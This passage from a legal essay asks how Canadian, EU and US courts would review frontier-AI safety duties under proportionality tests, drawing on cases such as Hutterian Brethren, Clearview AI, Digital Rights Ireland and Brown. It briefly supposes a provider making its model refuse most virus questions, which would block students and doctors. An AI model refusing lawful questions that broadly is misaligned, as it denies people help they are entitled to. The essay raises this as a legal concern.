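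Parliament tried again with the Tobacco Act of 1997. It banned lifestyle advertising and advertising that could appeal to young people, but allowed companies to give adults information about their products, for example in publications whose readers were at least 85% adults. Regulations enlarged the warnings from a third to half of a packet's main panels, and companies could now attribute them to Health Canada. In *Canada v. JTI-Macdonald* (2007), the Court unanimously upheld the whole scheme, though it read one part narrowly so that the Act wouldn't prevent tobacco companies from publishing genuine scientific research.

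The court upheld the larger warnings even though they took up more of the companies' packaging than those in the first law. Their size mattered less than whether the government could give a reason for it, and there was evidence that bigger warnings work better. Similarly, a court might accept an expensive AI safety test that finds dangers cheaper tests miss, but reject even a minor reporting duty if the government can't explain why it is needed.

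### A real and substantial alternative

The Supreme Court of Canada gave the most detailed account of this step in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). The Hutterites are a Christian group who farm communally, and members of the Wilson Colony believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to willingly have their photographs taken. Alberta had put photographs on driving licences since 1974 but had exempted religious objectors. In 2003 it ended the exemption and began to store every driver's photograph in a facial recognition database, to stop anyone from getting a second licence under another name. About 450 people held licences without photographs, and 56% of them lived in Hutterite colonies.

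The province offered to let members carry licences without a photograph, as long as it could keep one in the database. The colony refused, because its members would still have to be photographed. It proposed instead that they get licences with no photograph taken, stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes". Two lower courts sided with the colony, but the Supreme Court upheld the rule by four votes to three.

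McLachlin, by now chief justice, wrote that an alternative only has to achieve the law's aim "in a real and substantial manner", not to exactly the same degree as the law. She warned courts against accepting an aim so precisely defined that only the government's own measure could meet it. In principle this helps challengers, because a slightly less effective alternative can still defeat the law.

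The colony's proposal still failed. A stamp might stop a thief from using a stolen licence, but it wouldn't stop someone from assuming the driver's identity and forging a document. The province would have no picture to check the forgery against. McLachlin thought this would "significantly compromise" the province's aim. The colony replied that very few people would ask for an exemption, so the extra risk would be small. In her view, the colony was conceding that some risk would remain, and its argument belonged in the final balancing, where the majority also ruled for Alberta.

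The two parts of this reasoning are hard to reconcile. McLachlin said that alternatives need not be equally effective, but she rejected the colony's proposal partly because only a universal rule could reduce the risk "as much as possible". Justice Louis LeBel, in dissent, didn't want to treat the aim as fixed. He thought an alternative could be acceptable even if the government achieved somewhat less of its aim, and that a court should consider the aim, the law and the alternatives together. This resembles Fallon's view that American judges have to trade some effectiveness for freedom.

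Much therefore depends on how a court describes the aim. Justice Rosalie Abella, also dissenting, pointed out that more than 700,000 Albertans had no driving licence and weren't in the database, so adding perhaps 250 Hutterites would do little against identity theft. The majority answered that Alberta had the narrower aim of protecting the licensing system from misuse, and that any gap in the database would harm that aim. It also refused to make the province photograph everyone before it could photograph drivers.

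An AI developer could face the same difficulty. If the aim is to prevent a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, the developer can argue that its own tests would achieve this in a real and substantial manner. But if the aim is to give a regulator comparable results for every model above a threshold, tests that each company designs for itself fail almost by definition. The government would prefer to describe the aim in the second way, and the developer would quote McLachlin's warning against doing so.

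A developer might have a stronger case for an exemption than the colony did. One missing photograph weakens the whole database because a forger can exploit the gap, whereas exempting a harmless model from further testing doesn't make the tests on other models less reliable. But someone has to establish that the model is harmless, and that may require many of the tests the developer wants to avoid.

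Two more points in the judgment favour the government. Alberta adopted the photograph rule by regulation, without a debate in the legislature, and the majority held that this is usually irrelevant. In *Playboy*, by contrast, the lack of a committee hearing counted against Congress. McLachlin also let Alberta rely on the move towards universal photographs in other provinces and countries. A Canadian government could likewise point out that the European Union already has frontier-model duties in force, and that companies selling there have to comply anyway.

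Courts apply these principles to statutes and regulations, but they would proceed differently if a regulator ordered one company to withdraw one model. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law, courts also applied the Oakes test to officials' discretionary decisions until the Supreme Court revisited the question in 2012. They now generally ask whether the official reasonably balanced the right against the aims of the statute.

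### Clearview and the search engines

The Canadian ruling closest to AI regulation concerns Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. Its software collects, or scrapes, pictures of faces from websites and social media, and its database holds billions of them. A customer uploads a photograph of someone and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages where the pictures appeared. The company left the Canadian market in July 2020, during a joint investigation by the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial ones. The commissioners concluded in February 2021 that it had broken their privacy laws. Alberta's commissioner later ordered it to stop offering its service in the province, stop collecting images of people there and delete those it had.

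Alberta's Personal Information Protection Act generally requires a company to get a person's consent to collect information about them. Publicly available information is exempt, but a regulation limited this exemption to information in a "publication" such as a magazine, book or newspaper, so pictures on social media didn't qualify. Clearview asked the Court of King's Bench, Alberta's superior trial court, to cancel the order and rule that the consent requirement violated section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter.

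Justice Colin Feasby gave judgment in May 2025. Sookman (2025), a technology lawyer who published long extracts from it, called it a "bombshell". Feasby first had to decide whether a program that copies photographs engages in expression. The Supreme Court had already held that section 2(b) protects the possession of expressive material, because people need it to form thoughts and opinions. He reasoned that the section can also protect gathering such material, even by a bot, when the gathering is part of a process that ends in conveying meaning. Clearview's process did, because its service conveyed information to its customers.

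Developers of AI models could use this reasoning. Training a model also begins with the automated collection of text and pictures and ends in a product that answers questions. A Canadian court that followed Feasby would probably accept that a limit on collecting training data limits expression. Testing is less directly part of this process, but a developer could argue that a rule against releasing untested models interrupts it too.

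Clearview conceded that Alberta's aim of giving people some control over information about themselves was important, and that requiring consent served it. The parties disputed minimal impairment and the final balancing. At both steps, Feasby looked mainly at how the rule affected ordinary search engines, which were not parties to the case.

Google also copies pictures of people from the internet and indexes them without asking each person. Feasby and the commissioner both read the law as making that illegal in Alberta. The commissioner pointed out that website owners can opt out of Google's index, but Clearview gave them no such choice. Feasby accepted the difference but found it irrelevant, because the law required prior consent from the person in the picture, which an opt-out for websites doesn't provide. People who post pictures without privacy settings generally expect search engines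 to find them, and some post them for that reason. He saw no justification for requiring search engines to get consent in such cases.

He traced the problem to the drafting. The exception depended on where the information came from, not on what the company wanted it for, so the law treated a search engine and a facial recognition database alike. He concluded that it was overbroad. In the final balancing, he found that the harm to search engines, and to the Albertans who depend on them, outweighed the benefits of the consent rule.

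He chose a narrow remedy, deleting the words about magazines, books and newspapers from the regulation so that "publication" took on its ordinary meaning of something intentionally made public. Pictures posted without privacy settings then fell within the exception. Alberta could amend the regulation again if it disliked the result.

Clearview still lost, because the same Act also requires a company to have a reasonable purpose for collecting personal information, whether or not it needs consent. Feasby agreed with the commissioner that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable. Mondaq reports that he distinguished it from a search engine's and cited the harm that mass surveillance does to society. He therefore upheld the order, although he struck down part of the regulation.

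### The appeals

The Alberta Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's appeal on 4 December 2026. *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026) reports that the judges agreed that the company had no reasonable purpose. They also rejected its argument that Alberta's law doesn't apply to an American company outside the Canadian market. Clearview had sold its service in the province before July 2020, and it had designed its business so that it couldn't avoid collecting Albertans' pictures. Alberta's law may likewise apply to foreign AI developers whose crawlers copy the open web.

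The result doesn't settle whether Feasby was right about overbreadth, because he too had upheld the order, on grounds that didn't depend on the consent rule. Clearview also lost in 2026 in the Court of Quebec and the British Columbia Court of Appeal. The British Columbia case is less useful on freedom of expression because, as Torys (2025) observed, the trial court never addressed that question. The law firm McInnes Cooper has argued that the federal privacy statute is vulnerable too, since its exception for publicly available information resembles Alberta's.

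### What the case means for AI rules

A developer could follow Clearview's strategy and challenge a law because of its effect on others. Suppose a Canadian statute required lengthy safety tests from anyone who trains a model with more than a certain amount of computation. The developer of a powerful chatbot could point to a university whose model is just as large but can do nothing dangerous. If the law had no way to exempt the university, a court might find it overbroad, even though Parliament meant it to cover models like the chatbot.

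The government would cite *Edwards Books*, under which judges aren't supposed to redraw thresholds. That argument works when a sensible threshold catches a few harmless cases close to the line. It didn't help Alberta, because the consent rule covered search engines as a class, along with their millions of users. How many harmless models a threshold catches is a question of fact, and a government would want to count them before anyone sues.

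A legislature could also make the law depend less on how much computation was used to train a model. The AI Act lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and a Canadian statute with a similar procedure would be harder to call overbroad. Clearview lost because of a rule about purpose, which let the commissioner distinguish between uses of the same pictures. The equivalent in a frontier-model law would be a duty that depends on what a model can do, with computation determining only which models need an initial assessment.

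Feasby's approach has a weakness that a government could exploit in a later case. Minimal impairment normally requires a comparison between the law and a milder alternative. He mostly reasoned that there was no good reason to regulate search engines, which is closer to saying that the law's aim didn't extend to them. The obvious alternative was an exception that depends on purpose, but he didn't examine in detail how well it would protect people from other companies that copy their pictures. That question would be hard to avoid with an AI threshold, because an exemption for apparently harmless models could let a dangerous one through.

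A government that loses may still get time to fix its law. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down this same Alberta Act because it prevented a union from recording people who crossed its picket line and using the pictures. The Court gave the legislature a year to amend the Act before the ruling took effect. A court could give Parliament similar time to redraft a testing duty while developers continued to comply with the old one.

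### The same company in Illinois

Clearview also fought a privacy law in the United States, with a different result. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric identifiers, including scans of facial geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Clearview argued that collecting and analysing public pictures was speech and that the Act should face strict scrutiny.

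In *ACLU v. Clearview AI* (2021), a state trial judge in Chicago agreed that the First Amendment gave the company some protection, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act didn't single out any topic or opinion. The Act left Clearview free to collect photographs and required consent only for turning them into "faceprints", the measurements software uses to recognise a face. The judge refused to dismiss the case. A federal judge rejected a similar defence in 2022. The state case ended that year in a settlement under which Clearview agreed not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States.

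The federal case has continued as a dispute over money. Clearview had little cash, so it offered the people in its database a share in the company. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the appeals court for Illinois and neighbouring states has since vacated that settlement because a representative of the nationwide class should have agreed to a deal with such "meager" benefits before the trial judge approved it. The ruling did not change the free-speech defence.

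Part of Alberta's consent rule failed under Canada's more deferential test, while the Illinois rule survived a First Amendment challenge, at least at an early stage. The usual assumption about deference would predict the opposite. The use of intermediate scrutiny explains some of the difference, but the drafting explains more. A search engine can index a photograph without measuring anyone's face, so the Illinois Act didn't threaten ordinary use of the web. The two outcomes suggest that a narrow rule can do better in the United States than a broad one does in Canada. They don't show that American courts are generally easier on regulation, because both come from trial courts and the laws differ in other ways.

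### Canadian AI bills

Canada has no frontier-model duties for a court to review. The government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger package on privacy. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of that term to later regulations. After much criticism, the responsible minister proposed amendments in 2023 that listed the high-impact uses and added separate duties for general-purpose systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister prorogued Parliament, which ends the session and all unfinished government bills.

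The first version would have been awkward to defend. A court couldn't have judged whether the duties went further than necessary until it knew which systems they covered. The missing definition wouldn't have made the law invalid by itself, because *Hutterian Brethren* allows a government to limit rights by regulation. AIDA also contained criminal offences, including releasing a system knowing it was likely to cause serious harm, and individuals could have gone to prison for up to five years less a day. Under *Irwin Toy*, a court would have had less reason to defer in a prosecution for one of those offences than in a dispute about testing.

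Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025, said soon afterwards that the government would put less emphasis on regulation. As of early December 2026, no bill with comparable duties on developers appears to have followed. The government has, however, returned to online harms with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would keep people under 16 from having social media accounts.

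The Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Why Bill C-34's Social Media Ban for Kids Is Unconstitutional* (2026) already raises a minimal impairment argument against that rule. It accepts that protecting children online is a legitimate aim but argues that a general ban is too blunt and too loosely connected to the actual risks. It cites a decision of 14 August 2026 in which the French Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar law, but acknowledges that the French and Canadian tests differ.

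The government could respond by citing *Irwin Toy*, where the Court also upheld a broad rule to protect children. But Quebec's law restricted advertisers, and children could still watch and say what they liked. Bill C-34 would take away teenagers' own means of expression and prevent harmless uses such as keeping in touch with a school team. A duty to test AI models would be easier to defend than Bill C-34, because a developer could still release its model after testing it. A ban on releasing any model above a certain size would be open to much the same objection as the ban on accounts.

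## Necessity and proportionality under the EU Charter

The EU Charter protects business and property as well as expression, so the EU institutions would have to justify almost any frontier-model duty, including those that might never face an Oakes review in Canada. The Court of Justice states much the same proportionality test in every case, but applies it strictly to laws that intrude on private life and leniently to most laws that regulate business.

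### What Article 52(1) requires

Article 52(1) of the *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) sets the conditions for limiting any Charter right. A limit must be "provided for by law", respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also genuinely serve an objective of general interest recognised by the Union or protect the rights of others.

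A limit on a Charter right is provided for by law if the act that permits it also defines its scope, though the wording can be fairly open. EU copyright law requires large platforms to make "best efforts" to keep certain works off their sites. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that phrase because a duty may have to keep pace with changing circumstances. The AI Act's "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" is about as vague and would probably pass too. The Act itself states who has to test models and reduce risks. A developer might object that most of the detail is in a code of practice that no legislature enacted, but the code is voluntary.

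Few laws damage the essence of a right, a core that no public interest can override, but those that do fail without any balancing. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union reviewed a directive that made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. The court called the interference "particularly serious" but found that it left the essence of privacy intact, because the companies didn't store the content of calls and messages. A testing duty even more clearly leaves the essence of business freedom intact, since the developer can sell its model afterwards. A permanent ban on training large models would come closer to damaging that essence.

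The next two conditions, an objective of general interest and suitability, are easy to meet. Public security is an objective of general interest, and in *Digital Rights Ireland* the Court added that Article 6 of the EU Charter gives people a right to security as well as to liberty. Some parties objected that the directive was unsuitable because criminals could switch to anonymous services, which it didn't cover. The Court replied that this made the directive less effective but not unsuitable. A developer who argued that safety tests miss some dangers would probably get the same answer.

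Necessity and the final balancing are harder. Under the Court's formula, the legislature must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures. Read literally, this is as demanding as the American least restrictive means test. In practice, its strictness depends largely on how closely the judges check the legislature's claim that no milder measure would have worked.

### The rights a developer could invoke

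Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, which covers economic activity, freedom of contract and free competition. A testing duty limits this freedom by adding costs and delaying a product. The AI Act's requirement that providers give technical information to companies that want to build on their models also limits it. But Article 16 recognises the freedom only "in accordance with European Union law and national laws and practices", which is weaker wording than that of most other Charter rights. The Court has concluded that public authorities may intervene in business activity in a "broad range" of ways.

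Article 17 protects property, but not the mere prospect of making money. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this distinction in *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013). Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law let other broadcasters use short extracts in their news programmes and pay only the extra cost of giving them access to the satellite signal, which in this case was nothing. Sky's exclusive rights had a market value, but Sky had bought them in August 2009, 20 months after the rule on extracts entered into force, so it had never acquired a right to charge more.

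By the same reasoning, a developer that trained a model after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 could hardly claim a property right to sell it untested. Its copyrights would give it a better claim, because Article 17 expressly protects intellectual property, but a duty to test a model doesn't take them away.

Article 11 of the Charter protects the freedom to give and receive information. It corresponds to Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg, and Article 52(3) of the Charter gives corresponding rights the same meaning as in the Convention. The Strasbourg court protects the means of spreading information as well as its content. A developer could argue that a rule delaying a model's release restricts such a means and keeps information from users. The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided whether a model's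 output counts as expression.

Article 7 protects private life and communications. Lind and Strand (2011) point out in *A New Proportionality Test for Fundamental Rights?* that the matching Convention right extends to professional life and even to the "privacy" of companies. In *Varec* (2008), the Court of Justice recognised the protection of business secrets as a general principle of EU law. A developer could rely on these cases if the Commission demanded its test records. Its objection would be much stronger if the law required it to publish the records, because Commission officials must keep what they receive confidential.

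### Light review of economic laws

According to Lind and Strand, the Court has traditionally upheld EU legislation unless it was manifestly inappropriate. Under this test, the challenger bears the heavy burden of proving that an equally effective alternative exists, and where the legislature has made a policy choice, judges may ask little more than whether it was reasonable. In *Vodafone* (2010), for example, mobile operators challenged EU caps on the price of calls made abroad. They argued that capping the wholesale prices operators charge each other would have been enough. The Court let the legislature cap retail prices too, because legislators could reasonably doubt that operators would pass the savings on to customers.

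*Sky Österreich* compares the rule under review with a milder alternative and never uses the words "manifestly inappropriate", although it is often cited as an example of light review. The alternative would have let Sky charge a fee reflecting what it had paid for the matches. The Court agreed that this would restrict Sky less, but held that the legislature "could legitimately consider" it less effective because a high fee might deter poorer broadcasters from showing extracts. The Court upheld the rule after noting, in the final balancing, that extracts could last no more than 90 seconds, could appear only in general news programmes and had to name their source.

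The 2014 case note *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information* calls this review "very thorough". The Court examined the structure of the law closely but required little evidence. It cited no broadcaster that a fee had deterred, and the public broadcaster ORF had previously agreed to pay Sky €700 a minute. In *Playboy*, the US Supreme Court struck down a law because the government hadn't shown why so few households used the milder alternative. The German and Austrian constitutional courts had also been stricter than the Court of Justice, since both had held that a right to make short news reports free of charge was disproportionate.

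If a court reviewed a testing duty in this way, the developer would probably lose on necessity. The developer could propose that each company design its own tests, and the EU institutions could answer that some companies might design weak ones. Under *Sky Österreich*, a plausible explanation of that kind may be enough, even if nobody has compared the two approaches.

### Close review of intrusions on private life

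The directive in *Digital Rights Ireland* required companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, for between six months and two years. Its purpose was to help the police investigate serious crime. Digital Rights Ireland, a company that campaigns for human rights in communications, challenged the Irish rules as the owner of a mobile phone. More than 11,000 applicants brought similar proceedings in Austria.

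The Court explained that the legislature's discretion depends on factors including the area of law, the nature of the right, and the seriousness and purpose of the interference. Here the interference affected the private lives of practically the entire European population, so review had to be strict. The legislature could limit the protection of personal data only as far as was "strictly necessary", however important the fight against crime and terrorism was.

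The Court declared the whole directive invalid for several reasons. It covered everyone, including people with no connection to any crime and those, such as lawyers, whose communications are confidential by law. It left each member state to define the serious crimes that justified access to the records, and it didn't require a court or independent body to approve access first. It set the same minimum storage period for every kind of record, useful or not. Its security rules let companies take cost into account when deciding how well to protect the records.

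The Court looked for limits and safeguards that a careful legislature would have included, and found few. It did not ask whether a particular milder law would work equally well. Justice Feasby reasoned similarly in *Clearview* when he held that Alberta's consent rule was overbroad.

Frontier-model duties mostly concern a few companies and their products, and they don't require anyone to collect information about ordinary people. A different Union law on AI safety could, for example by making developers store every chatbot conversation for two years so that the police could look for people planning attacks. Such a law would closely resemble the 2006 directive, and it might even violate the essence of the right to privacy, because the companies would be storing what people wrote.

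### Farm subsidies and the missing alternatives

*Schecke* (2010) is an example of close review in which the legislature couldn't show that it had considered a milder measure. EU law required member states to publish, on a public, searchable website, the names of everyone who received certain farm subsidies, their place of residence or business, its postcode and the amount they received. Hartmut Eifert, a full-time farmer, and Volker und Markus Schecke GbR, a farming partnership, asked a German court to stop the state of Hesse from publishing their details.

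The Court of Justice accepted that taxpayers have a right to know how public money is spent. But it found no evidence that the Council and the Commission had considered ways of publishing the information that would intrude less on private life, such as distinguishing between recipients by the amount of aid or by how often and for how long they received it. It therefore held the rules invalid as they applied to individuals.

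The Court upheld the same rules for legal persons, such as companies, so the partnership lost, although Eifert won. A legal person could rely on privacy and data protection only if its official name identified a human being, as the partnership's did. The Court still found the publication proportionate, because the law already requires legal persons to publish more about themselves than individuals, and because checking whether every company's name identified a person would have placed an unreasonable burden on the authorities.

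Lind and Strand think the Court gave transparency too little weight and observe that it seems to have shifted the burden of proof. The farmers didn't have to prove that a milder form of publication would work equally well, because it was enough that the institutions had not examined one. Canadian judges reasoned similarly in *RJR-MacDonald*, where the government had studied alternatives to an advertising ban and then withheld the results.

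Most AI developers could make little use of the ruling on natural persons because they are companies whose names do not identify any individual, but their employees could make more use of it. If a law required developers to publish safety reports naming the staff who approved each model, those staff could argue that the legislature should first have considered publishing job titles instead, or giving the names only to the regulator.

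### Upload filters and their safeguards

In *Poland v Parliament and Council*, the Court examined a duty more like testing a model before release. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes platforms such as YouTube liable when users upload protected works without permission. A platform avoids liability if it makes its best efforts to get a licence, removes works quickly when the owners complain, and makes its best efforts to stop specified works from appearing. Poland argued that the last condition forces platforms to filter uploads automatically, and that filters also block lawful material such as parodies and quotations.

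The EU institutions replied that the directive didn't mention filters, but at the hearing they couldn't name any other way for a large platform to comply. The Court therefore attributed the restriction to the legislature. It could treat a vague AI safety duty the same way. If providers had only one practical way to meet the duty, the Court would review that method even if the law left the choice to them.

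Poland proposed a milder law, under which platforms would only have to seek licences and remove works after complaints. The Court accepted that this would restrict expression less but held that it would protect copyright less effectively. This precedent is discouraging for a developer who wants to report incidents after release instead of testing beforehand, because the Court allowed the legislature to require prevention even for a harm that money can compensate.

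The Court upheld the filtering duty because it was "accompanied by the necessary safeguards", in the words of its April 2022 press release. Platforms must make their best efforts to block infringing works, but they have an absolute duty not to block lawful ones. The directive rules out general monitoring, and copyright owners must first supply the relevant information about their works. Users can complain about a blocked upload, and a person must review the decision. The Court added that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would violate freedom of expression.

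Article 55 of the AI Act has no equivalent safeguard for users. A provider might reduce the risk of biological weapons by making its model refuse most questions about viruses, and the article does not expressly require it to keep answering students and doctors. The Court would probably deal with this by interpretation. In *Poland* it repeated that it reads EU legislation, as far as possible, in a way that keeps it valid, so it could hold that "mitigate" means reducing risks without blocking lawful uses more than necessary. The Court might then reject a developer's challenge to the duty but narrow what the duty requires.

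### How to bring a challenge

Poland could challenge the directive directly before the Court, because member states don't have to show that a law affects them in particular. It first asked the Court to remove only the filtering duties. The Court refused to consider this request because, without those duties, Article 17 would have become a quite different law that favoured the platforms. Poland therefore had to challenge the whole article. A similar problem would arise if someone asked the Court to delete the testing duty from Article 55 but keep the duty to reduce risks, because a provider can hardly reduce risks it hasn't looked for.

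The deadline for a direct action against the AI Act itself has passed, but later measures can be challenged for two months. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains that, since the Treaty of Lisbon, companies have been able to challenge a "regulatory act" without showing that it concerns them individually, provided it directly affects them and needs no implementing measures. The term covers general rules that are not legislation. If the Commission lowered the computation threshold by a delegated act, a developer newly included in the systemic-risk class could try to challenge the act on this basis. The Commission would probably reply that the new threshold affects a company only through later decisions.

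The more likely route is still to challenge a fine or designation in the General Court and argue that the rule behind it is invalid, an argument known as a plea of illegality. Amazon did this to contest its designation under the Digital Services Act. If the plea succeeds, the General Court annuls the decision and declines to apply the rule in that case. The rule remains in force for other companies, though the Commission could hardly keep enforcing it. In cases about fines under the AI Act, the court can also raise or lower the amount, so a company that sues risks a higher fine.

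The third route begins in a national court, which cannot declare EU legislation invalid but can refer the question to the Court of Justice, as happened in *Sky Österreich*, *Schecke* and *Digital Rights Ireland*. This can take years, as it did for Digital Rights Ireland, which sued in August 2006 and got a ruling in April 2014. The route is also harder to use against the general-purpose AI chapter, because the Commission enforces that chapter and national regulators rarely make decisions that a developer could contest. A private dispute might work. If a customer sued a developer for technical information that the Act requires it to share, the developer could argue in its defence that the duty is invalid.

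Under *TWD* (1994), a company that clearly could have challenged a Commission decision directly, but didn't do so in time, can't dispute the decision's validity later in a national court. A developer that disagrees with a designation should therefore sue within the two-month deadline.

### Which strength of review would apply

A frontier-model duty can affect both business and expression, and the Court has no fixed rule for how strictly to review such cases. Solicitors Journal's *A strict approach to privacy* says that the Court nearly always expresses proportionality in terms of necessity but applies it "more or less rigidly depending on the area". The factors from *Digital Rights Ireland* are the best guide available.

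Most of these factors favour light review. The duties regulate a technical industry, fall on companies, and leave those companies free to sell their products. Their purpose also matters, because when two fundamental rights conflict, the Court looks for a fair balance between them and tends to give the legislature more room. Lind and Strand suggest that the Court found it easier to be strict in *Schecke* because a fundamental right was weighed only against a general interest, transparency. The EU institutions would argue that frontier-model duties protect life and security, which are also Charter rights. Where the science is uncertain, they could invoke the precautionary principle, which allows the Union to act before a risk is proven.

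Developers can answer that business freedom deserves more respect than it received in *Sky Österreich*. Neves (2023), in *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, argues that Article 16 is not a "diminished" right, and that the urgency of regulating AI doesn't by itself justify restricting it. Some case law supports this view. O'Connor (2024), in *Business Freedoms and Fundamental Rights in European Union Law*, contrasts a restrictive conception of Article 16 with an expansive one. The best-known example of the expansive conception is *Alemo-Herron* (2013), in which British employees of a company that had taken over a council's leisure services claimed pay rises under agreements the company had no power to negotiate. The Court held that binding the company to those agreements could damage the very essence of its freedom. But the AI Act lets a developer choose its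 own testing methods, which gives it much more control over its business than that company had.

The argument from freedom of expression is more promising. In *Poland*, the Court cited Strasbourg case law under which restrictions imposed before publication need a "particularly tight legal framework". A developer could argue that compulsory testing before release is such a restriction. The institutions would reply that the upload filters at issue in that case examine each message, whereas a safety test examines a product once and doesn't stop anyone from publishing a particular opinion. They could also point to *Neptune Distribution* (2015), in which the Court considered expression and business freedom together and upheld limits on what mineral-water labels may claim.

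Authorities' discretion also depends on the type of speech. In *Copyright reforms in the online world from a fundamental rights perspective*, Oster (2026) writes that they have particularly wide discretion over commercial speech, which he contrasts with statements that contribute to a matter of public interest. A safety report can be both, because a company publishes it partly to reassure customers, but whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe is a matter of public interest.

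The Court could also avoid the choice by deciding the case under one right alone. In *Digital Rights Ireland* it struck down the directive for violating the rights to privacy and data protection, and saw no need to examine expression. If the Court treated a testing or security duty as mainly a limit on business, it would probably apply the lenient approach of *Sky Österreich*. It would find expression harder to ignore if the law made a company publish its opinion on a contested risk, or made its model refuse to answer lawful questions. For those duties, the institutions would be wise to prepare for close review and keep a record of the milder versions they rejected.

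## How much proof of an uncertain catastrophe each court requires

A record of rejected alternatives is useful only if it explains what each one would have failed to prevent, and such a record can contain little about a catastrophe that has never happened.

Suppose that, without any law, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses an AI model to kill a million people. Tests prescribed by law would halve that chance, and tests that companies design themselves would cut it by 40%. On average, the prescribed tests would save 100 more lives a year but prevent only one extra disaster every 10,000 years, so no statistics could confirm that they work better.

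Judges therefore have to decide who loses when evidence is missing, and that decision can matter more than the wording of the test. A government can pass the least restrictive means test if judges accept its prediction that a milder law would leave people in danger, yet fail the gentler-sounding minimal impairment test if they insist on data that nobody has. According to *Proportionality and precaution* (Friedman and Sangiuliano, 2025), courts that always demand proof prevent governments from acting against dangers that are hard to measure, but courts that stop demanding it may end up accepting whatever the government says.

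### Prediction in American courts

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. The Court applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out games for their content. California admitted that it couldn't show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, and asked the Court to accept the legislature's prediction, which was based on conflicting psychological studies.

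Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, refused. The Court had accepted a prediction of this kind in a cable television case, but only under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice". He also found the studies unpersuasive. Some had found that children made louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game, and the state's main expert conceded that cartoons had similar effects. Breyer, dissenting, attached long lists of studies on both sides and argued that judges should leave such a disagreement to the legislature.

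A developer would quote *Brown* against any frontier-model duty subject to strict scrutiny, since nobody can show a direct causal link between today's models and a mass-casualty attack. But in *Brown*, researchers had been able to study children who played violent games and had found only small effects, which was some evidence that the danger was small. Nobody can run an experiment on whether a model will help to start a pandemic, so the lack of such a study is much weaker evidence of safety. The Court in *Brown* didn't decide whether the state still bears the whole risk of uncertainty when such an experiment is impossible.

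The government would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to give foreign terrorist organisations "material support", including training and expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the plaintiffs that intermediate scrutiny was too lenient, because the law restricted what they could say. He applied a "more demanding" standard, without calling it strict scrutiny, and the Court upheld the law by six votes to three.

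The government had no proof that lessons in international law had ever led to an attack. It predicted that the PKK might use negotiations to buy time, and that outside help would free the group's resources for violence and make it look more respectable. Roberts accepted these predictions because Congress and the State Department had both reached the same conclusion, and because judgments about national security often have to rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". Breyer dissented here too, but this time he wanted more proof from the government.

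The Court deferred to a prediction again in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), this time under intermediate scrutiny. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data of TikTok's American users, since China had better ways to spy on people. The Court answered that Congress only had to draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, even if China hadn't yet used the app in this way. TikTok also proposed milder measures, such as limits on sharing data, but the Court left the choice of measure to Congress.

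These cases suggest that an American government should present a frontier-model duty as a matter of national security. This is plausible for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and harder to argue for harmful manipulation. But *Holder* was about foreign terrorists, and Roberts wrote that he wasn't suggesting Congress could impose the same ban on support for domestic organisations, so an American developer could argue its case is closer to *Brown*. A developer challenging a state law could argue the same, because the Court in *Holder* deferred to the branches of the federal government that conduct foreign policy and receive intelligence, and California's legislature does neither.

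### Reasoned apprehension of harm in Canada

In Oakes, the Supreme Court of Canada asked for "cogent and persuasive" evidence. Friedman and Sangiuliano trace how the Court moved away from this standard when a harm was hard to prove. By 1992, in an obscenity case, Parliament needed only a "reasoned apprehension of harm". Under this standard, the government must give good reasons to expect the harm but needn't prove scientifically that it will happen.

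*R. v. Sharpe* (2001) applied the standard to a ban on possessing child pornography. The accused argued that the evidence didn't show that possession, rather than production, leads to the abuse of children. Experts disagreed about some of the links, including whether such material makes offenders more or less likely to act. McLachlin held that Parliament didn't need scientific unanimity and upheld the ban. But she also read two exceptions into it, one of them for written or drawn material that a person makes alone and keeps private, because the risk to children there was small. Even under the relaxed standard of proof, Parliament therefore had to limit the law to cases where the apprehension of harm was reasonable.

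Three years later, *Harper v. Canada* (2004) extended the idea to elections. Stephen Harper challenged a law that limited outside groups' campaign advertising to $150,000 nationally and $3,000 in any one electoral district. Parliament feared that wealthy groups would drown out everyone else. There was no solid evidence that this had happened or would happen, but the majority thought the fear reasonable and upheld the limits. McLachlin was among the three dissenters, who considered the danger hypothetical.

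The Court had been less trusting in *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), where it struck down a ban on publishing new opinion polls in the last days of a campaign. The government feared that inaccurate polls would mislead voters. The Court held that the government couldn't fill the gaps in its evidence with common sense, because the harm wasn't part of Canadians' everyday knowledge or experience.

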